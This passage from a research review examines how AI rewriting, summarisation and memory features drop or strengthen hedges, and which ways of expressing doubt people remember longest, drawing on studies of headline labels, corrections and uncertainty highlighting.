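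The first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 pieces of information in it, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges, and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces were left at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after one relay. The final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost information.

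This is weaker evidence about hedges than it sounds, because the researchers tracked only two. One of them, the mayor's "acknowledged concerns", isn't a hedge in the sense used here, since it doesn't mark a claim as uncertain. The other was a councilman's prediction that the budget was "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that such a prediction could become a flat assertion by the end of the chain. But the claims they tracked disappeared as fast as the hedges did, so the whole prediction may have disappeared, not just its hedge. Liu and Fox Tree found something similar in people, who left hedged details out of retellings. If the prediction disappeared, a reader would not learn that the budget was likely to increase, but would not be too sure of it either.

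In the second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts had the same factual content but ranged from very hedged ("remains speculative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). They sent each text through 100 chains and scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 relays they all scored close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

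The model softened strong claims as well as strengthening weak ones. Removing "mathematical fact" from a text about sweeteners was reasonable, but the changes also removed most of the information that the wording had carried. The average gap between the more hedged half of the texts and the more assertive half fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. A claim based on a large trial and one based on a single small study would both end up sounding moderately confident. Someone reading the relayed versions would know as little about which claims were hedged as someone who had read the originals and forgotten every hedge.

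### What readers thought of the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text. In the sweetener experiment, people read one hedged and one assertive text, either both as first written or both after the relays, and rated them from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
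| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

People found the relayed versions more credible, whether the wording had become more or less certain. This could be a sensible reaction to odd prose, because both originals were far more extreme than anything an assistant would normally write. It is more worrying that willingness to share the hedged text rose by a full point after it was relayed, because the text had by then lost much of its doubt. Anyone readers passed the claim on to would have had no way of knowing that the doubt had been there. However, although readers found the relayed versions more credible, they were no more willing to use sweeteners.

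In a recall test of four factual questions about the library article, people who read the original answered 81% correctly, compared with 42% for people who read the relayed version. Both groups answered in the same session as they read, so the difference mostly reflects what the shorter text left out. Most readers of the relayed version knew the size of the investment (78%) and the share of residents who supported it (88%), but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it.

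They also rated the relayed article as less sufficient than the original (2.86 compared with 3.49), so many of them sensed that something was missing. A missing hedge is probably harder to notice than missing figures, because a claim like "the supplement interferes with your medicine" sounds complete without one.

### A single rewrite

Few answers pass through 100 models, so for most users the first rewrite matters more than the last. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased the sentences, turned the findings into news, or simplified the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which.

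Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%. The figures for radiology were lower, at 13% to 38%. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Scientific sentences that started out uncertain were the most affected, and four of the five models made them more certain between 50% and 75% of the time. One radiology report listed lung disease among several possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

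Many of these changes must be slight, because the 129 people who compared 240 of the pairs often disagreed about which text was more certain. Still, GPT-5.4 mini's judgements were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were.

Belem and colleagues also found that models softened firm statements, but less often than they strengthened tentative ones. Models may have softened the sweetener texts more because those included claims like "irrefutable fact", which scientists seldom make and which leave a lot to tone down. In both experiments, hedged text tended to become firmer.

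When each model paraphrased its own output five times, nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences firmer than the original after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing doubt or certainty as the scientific ones, so there were more for each round to remove. In this respect, an answer about a medicine may be more like the radiology sentences than the scientific ones.

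Larger models still often changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, while GPT-5.4 did so for 46%, about the same as the smallest model in its family. Rates were lower when models rewrote whole documents. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. These figures cover only the claims that the models kept, and Belem and colleagues have not checked the document method against people's judgements as thoroughly as the news method.

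### Summaries that lose the caveat

A summary can keep the word "may" and still overstate a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They measured how broad the claims were rather than counting hedges. A summary counted as broader if it turned a result about the people in a trial into a statement about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

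According to one abstract, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the condition. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. A summary of the supplement answer could leave out "the only evidence is one small study" in the same way.

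Peters and Chin-Yee tried both a plain request for a summary and one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the shares of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, that contained a broad conclusion:

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
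| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across all the models and abstracts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ reliably from the originals. On 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in summaries by experts writing for doctors.

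A broad conclusion isn't always wrong, and newer models have since replaced all ten of these models. But the broad claims often contained words like "may" and "suggests", so counting hedges would have missed much of the overstatement. If a summary keeps "may interfere" but leaves out the small study, a user rereading it gets a vaguer warning than the one they first read. They can see there is some doubt, but not why, or what further evidence would settle it.

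### What an assistant saves

Many assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next. According to *The hedge doesn't get saved* (2026), a short guide for people who use AI at work, the major products store a tidied summary of what users say rather than a transcript. Whoever designs the summary has to decide how it handles expressions of doubt.

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products for AI agents that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. In the test conversations, the user mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Alice later lost that role. If the conversation also mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and an assistant relying on them gave Alice no access she shouldn't have had. If the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept a flat statement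 that Alice had been promoted, with no warning that it might be out of date. The assistant then wrongly granted 69% of Alice's requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

A store that kept each message word for word preserved the tentative phrasing that the two products removed. A third product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 tries, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12, while also keeping the original message. Kwon built these cases by hand, with only four conversations for each version of the Alice story, all about access rights. They show that memory software can remove hedges without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

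A much larger test had a similar result. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two personal-assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a questionable claim in one chat, for example that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The researchers then wiped that chat, leaving only the assistant's own notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

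In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference. In 25.0%, the note no longer showed where the claim had come from. The assistants relied on the claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs when they had saved it and 35.6% when they hadn't. The newest models relied on such claims much less often overall, but still did so more than twice as often when they had saved them as when they hadn't.

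Wording affected whether the assistants saved a claim. Hermes-Agent saved it in 23% of runs when the user presented it as a personal opinion, and in 57% when the user presented it as a procedure to follow in future. For OpenClaw, the figures were 7% and 77%. If assistants treat their own hedged answers like users' opinions, they would not save most hedged claims, and would save some of the rest as facts. Neither Kwon nor Mao and colleagues tested this.

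Mao and colleagues also tested ways to undo the damage, using one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, when the user took the claim back in conversation, the assistant's reliance on it in related questions fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the assistant to correct or delete the note reduced this to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified reduced it to 27.8%. The supplement user might likewise tell the assistant that the interaction turned out not to be real, and still get advice weeks later that rests on the old note.

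### Can a model check that the hedge is still there?

Explicit instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of findings whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from strengthening claims more often than they weakened them, and even then about 40% of the rewrites changed the certainty.

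Users could also ask a second model to compare the rewrite with the original. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this on 80 passages by changing one expression in each, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "often" to "always". Four models then judged whether each changed passage kept its original meaning. They wrongly approved 16% of the passages when nothing else had changed, and 54% when another model had also reworded the text around the altered sentence.

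The models sometimes approved a rewrite even when they had identified the change. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved one while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With a short checklist that included qualifications, frequency and possibility, the four models wrongly approved only 6%. Gemma made most of the remaining mistakes. GLM became a little too strict, rejecting 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed. The checklist may work better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies because it lists what has to stay the same, although the checklist was for checking texts and the request was for writing them.

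Catching a dropped hedge early matters because later versions will lack it too. Kaliutau cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of news stories about health research. Of the stories based on university press releases that overstated a causal claim, 81% also overstated it, compared with 18% of those based on more careful releases.

Users need the original wording to check whether a summary kept a hedge. Those who still have the old conversation can compare the two, but *The hedge doesn't get saved* points out that memory panels show what the assistant wrote down, not the sentence it came from. Users who can't find that sentence have to rely on their own memory of whether it included a "probably".

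## Which ways of expressing doubt last longest?

Users who can't find the original answer have to remember its doubts unaided. In experiments with delays of a week or more, doubts lasted best when they came right after the claim or when people were told what was true instead. Both findings come from studies of news headlines that people learned were true or false. No delayed test appears to have compared ways of hedging in an AI assistant's answers, so applying these findings to hedges takes some guesswork.

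A remedy only has to make users remember the doubt for as long as they remember the claim. A user who has forgotten both that the supplement interferes and that the evidence was thin has lost some information, but is not overconfident.

### Before, during or after the claim

An assistant can put its doubt before the claim ("I'm not sure, but"), inside it ("probably interferes") or after it ("though I'm not certain"). *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared similar positions for "true" and "false" labels on headlines. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from 1 to 4. Some saw the label just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

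| Position of the label | Headlines misjudged after a week | Belief in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | +0.04 |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| After | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |

*Differences from the control group. Belief is on the 1 to 4 scale, and the +0.04 could be chance.*

Labels shown after a headline appear about three times as effective as labels shown with it, but most of that advantage came from true headlines, which people believed much more a week later if the "true" label came last. For false headlines, the difference between −0.12 and −0.08 could be chance. Hedges are meant to lower belief, so an assistant would probably gain less from moving them to the end than the 25.3% suggests.

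Brashier and colleagues think that a label shown after people have rated a headline has a lasting effect because it works as feedback on whether they were right. People remember feedback especially well when it surprises them, for example when they were confident and wrong. A label that comes first can't surprise them in this way, and it may lead them to ignore the headline altogether.

If people kept false beliefs because they resisted changing their minds, early labels should have worked best, since readers would have had no belief to change yet. The opposite happened, which suggests that corrections wear off because people store both the claim and the correction, then forget the correction. The meta-analysis of the truth effect also suggests that later corrections work better. Ye and colleagues found that telling people a statement was false after a delay reduced the truth effect by 1.12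 standard deviations, about twice as much as qualifiers did. The figure comes from only seven results, and it doesn't show what happens over days.

However, feedback can only correct an opinion that the reader has already formed. Brashier and colleagues acknowledge that people who scroll without judging what they read may gain less from a label shown after a claim, and the same could be true of a user who skims a long answer.

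Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found a different ranking. They showed people 15 headlines, including three they had invented, and warned them that these three were "entirely made up and false". The warning came before the headline, under it, or after people had rated it. In the first session, people who saw the warning before or under the headline believed the false stories much less than people who had not yet seen it. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the stories again without warnings, and belief had returned to a moderate level in all three groups. People again found false stories that suited their politics more believable, a bias that the early warnings had almost removed.

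After two weeks, belief in the political stories was lowest among people who had seen the warning before the headline. It was 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale than among those who had seen the warning under the headline, and 0.14 points lower than among those who had seen it after the headline, though the smaller difference could be chance. The experiment had no group without warnings, so it can't show how much any of the warnings still reduced belief.

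The two studies got different results for early warnings, perhaps because Grady's covered the headline until people clicked to acknowledge it. An "I'm not sure, but" that takes half a second to read is more like Brashier's early label, which had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines. In both studies, people believed false headlines less when the warning came after the headline than when it appeared alongside it. The gap was 0.04 points in Brashier's experiments and about 0.15 in Grady's, although either could be due to chance. Neither study gives an assistant a reason to prefer a "probably" in the middle of the sentence.

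Grady and colleagues also found signs that people remembered the stories without the warnings. Among participants who had seen the warning first, those who were surer they had seen a headline before believed it more. A fifth of all participants said they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the study, which was impossible. Someone who makes the same mistake about an assistant's claim would think they had two sources for it.

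### Judging and recalling

Another approach is to have readers judge whether a statement is true as they first read it. In the meta-analysis, people who did this showed a much weaker truth effect, at least for about two days. One explanation, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, is that they store their own "true" or "false" tag with the statement.

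To resist the truth effect, people have to make the right kind of judgement when they first see a claim. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people who first rated statements for interest later showed the usual truth effect, but people who first rated them for truth did not. For headlines, repetition had a larger effect after people had rated how funny they were than after they had rated how willing they would be to share them. Practice at spotting falsehoods isn't enough by itself. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that people who review online posts for a living were also susceptible to the effect, and that prompts to think about accuracy protected them.

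The effect of this approach fades quickly, and readers remember their own verdict rather than the assistant's doubt. A user who decides that the supplement claim sounds right may become surer of it than the assistant was.

Having people recall what they read might slow the fading, because retrieving something from memory strengthens it more than rereading does. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023) tried this with fact-checking articles in *Combatting rumors around the French election*. In one experiment, 341 Americans each read an article explaining why a rumour from the 2017 election was false, such as the claim that Emmanuel Macron had worn an earpiece during a debate. About half then answered questions about the article. A week later, everyone answered the questions.

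The immediate test improved people's memory but didn't affect their beliefs. A week later, people who had taken it got 11 percentage points more of the detailed questions right than people who hadn't. Average belief in the eight plainly false rumours, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 before the article, 1.8 just after it and 2.6 a week later. The 0.8-point rise over the week was the same in both groups.

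Collier, Pillai and Fazio (2023), in *Multiple-choice quizzes improve memory for misinformation debunks, but do not reduce belief*, tested whether the quiz's design might explain why it didn't reduce belief. In their first experiment, the quiz asked about background details, such as what Crohn's disease is. In the second, it asked why the claim was false. People who took that quiz answered 61% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 34% for those who didn't, but belief in the claim was the same in both groups. In the third, 206 people read articles about two true and two false political claims, so remembering that they had read about a claim would not tell them whether it was true. A week later, quizzes had doubled the share of details they could recall, from 10% to 20%, but had no effect on belief.

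In Fazio's experiments, people who remembered more of an article also believed the rumour less. The quiz results suggest that the details themselves did not cause this. Some readers may have been more attentive or more open to the article, and so both remembered and accepted it. Readers may also have kept the verdict without needing the reasons. Either way, helping a user recall that the supplement study was small might not make them more cautious.

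Participants in these experiments never had to recall how doubtful a claim was. An assistant could give users practice at this by asking "how sure would you be about this?" before they leave. There is no delayed test of whether that helps them remember the doubt. Few people would put up with the question after every answer, so an assistant would have to save it for claims that could do harm.

### A verdict, a reason or a replacement

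A bare hedge lowers confidence in a claim without putting anything in its place. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a replacement matters when correcting false headlines. People read headlines such as "The price of gasoline rose 25% in the first half of 2018" and rated their accuracy. They then saw one of three corrections for each false headline: the false detail labelled as false, the true detail (a rise of 15%) labelled as true, or both, one after the other. They rated the headlines again straight away, and once more after a week (351 people) or a month (369 different people).

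At first, the "false" label worked as well alone as it did with the true detail. After a week, the combination worked better. After a month it still did, and by then the label alone worked no better than the true detail alone. Belief rose over time with all three corrections, but after a month it was still lower than for uncorrected false headlines.

People were most likely to be certain that a headline had received a correction when they had seen both details, and least likely when they had seen only the "false" label. When they were certain on the first day but not a month later, their belief returned to about where it started. When they were not certain on either occasion, they found some headlines that had received only a "false" label slightly more believable than at the beginning.

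The combined correction stayed on screen for 16 seconds and the others for 8, so some of its advantage may come from extra reading time. Belief also tended to return when people forgot the correction, but the researchers didn't control who forgot, so they can't be sure that forgetting caused the return.

An assistant that is unsure usually has no true detail to offer, but it could name another possible explanation, such as that the patients in the small study reacted to a change in their dose rather than to the supplement. Evidence of arson helped in this way in the warehouse story, but readers were told of it as a fact. It is unknown whether a mere possibility would also help.

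An assistant can more often offer a caveat. The fact-checking articles that Fazio and colleagues used gave many reasons for doubt, and about two-thirds of the drop in belief remained after a week. The experiment had no group that saw only a verdict, so it doesn't show that the reasons made the effect last. How well reasons work also depends on the reader. The same articles lowered belief by only 0.7 points among French readers, who knew and cared more about the candidates. The researchers tested those readers only on the same day. A user with firm opinions about herbal medicine may be just as hard to persuade.

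### Numbers and stories

Expressing doubt as a number, such as "about 70% sure", may not help it last. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, gave people either statistics or stories about invented products. Over the next day, the statistics' effect on people's beliefs shrank by 73% and the stories' effect by 32%.

If the claim comes as a story and the doubt as a number, the doubt will therefore fade faster. Suppose that a vivid case of someone falling ill raises a user's belief by 20 points, and a statistic about how rarely this happens lowers it by 10. If the two effects add up and fade at those rates, the user is 10 points above their starting belief on the first day. A day later, 13.6 points of the story's effect and 2.7 of the statistic's remain, so the user is still 10.9 points above it. The statistic now cancels a fifth of the story's effect, down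 from half.

If the claim were given as a number and the doubt as a story, the claim would keep 5.4 of its 20 points and the doubt 6.8 of its 10, so the user would end up less inclined to believe the claim than before they asked. If both were given in the same form, the doubt would keep cancelling half of the claim's effect. On this reasoning, an assistant should either express the doubt in the same form as the claim or avoid illustrating uncertain claims with stories. Leaving out the story seems safer, since Musolff and colleagues found that stories kept some influence even after people learned they were irrelevant.

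The experiment used evidence about products, not an assistant's confidence in its own answer, and its one-day delay was short. A user might also remember "70%" better than an ordinary statistic, because it is the only number in the sentence.

### Marking the doubtful passages

Software can also show doubt outside the sentence, by highlighting the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that highlights doubtful words, sentences and relationships in long answers and ranks them in a side panel. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

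Eighteen people each prepared one AI-written text for a teammate with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that rated the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. They could check only five points in each text. U-Lens cut the average time from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. On average, they wasted 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements with U-Lens and 1.75 with the simpler display. Their judgements about the points they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, a difference that could be due to chance.

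The U-Lens study had no later memory test, so U-Lens may or may not help people remember what was doubtful. The most promising result came from the notes participants wrote for a teammate. Two researchers scored how well these notes summarised what the person had checked and what remained uncertain, and the average was 3.59 out of 5 with U-Lens and 2.75 without. People who forget a doubt can still find it in a written note, unless a later summary leaves it out.

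Mei and colleagues' preliminary interviews show why such a note matters. One of the 12 interviewees said that if a doubtful point wasn't important, they could "keep it in mind as uncertain" without looking into it. The memory experiments give more reason to distrust this strategy than any other.

Six of the 18 participants worried that the highlighting broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One hadn't read the unmarked text very carefully, and another said they would never check a sentence that the system hadn't marked. Brashier and colleagues describe the same problem with labels on news, which they call the implied truth effect. When some stories are labeled false, readers may assume that the rest are accurate. The more useful the highlights are, the more a user may trust the unmarked text. Eight participants also found the explanations too long or repetitive.

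Marks at the edge of the page may have very little effect. The articles in Fazio's experiments had an icon showing what kind of misinformation they dealt with. Immediately after reading, only 32% of readers in the first experiment could pick the correct icon, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The logos of news organisations that had endorsed the article appeared on the right, where websites often put advertisements. Readers guessed that there had been about three logos whether they had seen one, four or seven, and the number had no effect on belief. They had read only one article, so they did not overlook the marks because of repeated exposure. Users may also overlook the small print below a chat window.

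### Leaving the claim out, or repeating the doubt

The truth effect can't strengthen a claim that a user has never read. An assistant could therefore leave out claims it is unsure of and say only "I don't know of good evidence on this; ask a pharmacist." No study appears to have tested this with an assistant after a delay. By Sadi and colleagues' figures, about 17 of every 100 ordinary answers had a hedge, and about 11 of those 17 were wrong. Leaving out all 17 would remove about 11 wrong answers and about 6 right ones.

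Leaving out an uncertain claim works much better for reassurances than for warnings. If the assistant leaves out "probably safe with your medicine", the user has to ask someone else, as a careful user would anyway. If it leaves out "may interfere with your medicine", the user may take the combination without knowing about the possible risk.

The opposite remedy is to restate the doubt every time the topic returns. The nearest evidence comes from research on corrections. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes experiments in which people remembered a correction better if it came with a reminder of the false claim. This suggests that an assistant should repeat the claim and the doubt together. But repetition also makes the claim more familiar, which may be why Skurnik's repeated warnings backfired among older adults.

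Repeating the hedge also works only in conversations with the assistant, and only if its saved notes still contain the doubt. It doesn't help when a friend asks the user about the supplement, because the assistant can't add "probably" to the user's answer.

Hedging more often makes answers longer, and Kim's participants were less keen to use a system that said "I'm not sure". Readers may also stop noticing hedges that appear everywhere, although none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this. Brashier and colleagues suggest that "false" labels might work better when they are rare, because rare labels are more surprising. If that holds for hedges, an assistant should save them for its least reliable claims. But about 40% of the unhedged answers in Sadi's study were wrong, and a user who has learned to notice rare hedges will have even less reason to doubt unhedged answers.

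### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What researchers tested | Longest delay | With an AI assistant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the doubt after the claim | Labels and warnings on headlines | Two weeks | No | Better overall than labels shown with the headline after a week; little difference for false headlines |
| Put the doubt before the claim | Labels and warnings on headlines | Two weeks | No | No reliable effect on false headlines in one study, slightly the best in another |
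| Have the reader judge the claim | Truth ratings at first reading | Several days | No | Protection faded after about two days |
| Quiz the reader | Questions about fact-checking articles | One week | No | Better memory for details, no change in belief |
| Say what is true instead | "False" labels with the correct detail | One month | No | Lasted longer than either part alone |
| Give reasons for doubt | Fact-checking articles, with no bare verdict for comparison | One week | No | About two-thirds of the effect remained |
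| Match the form of claim and doubt | Stories and statistics, tested separately | One day | No | Statistics faded faster than stories |
| Mark doubtful passages | Highlights, rankings and explanations | None | Yes | Faster checking, less attention to unmarked text |
| Leave the claim out | No direct test | – | – | – |
| Repeat the doubt | Repeated warnings about consumer claims | Three days | No | Backfired among older adults |
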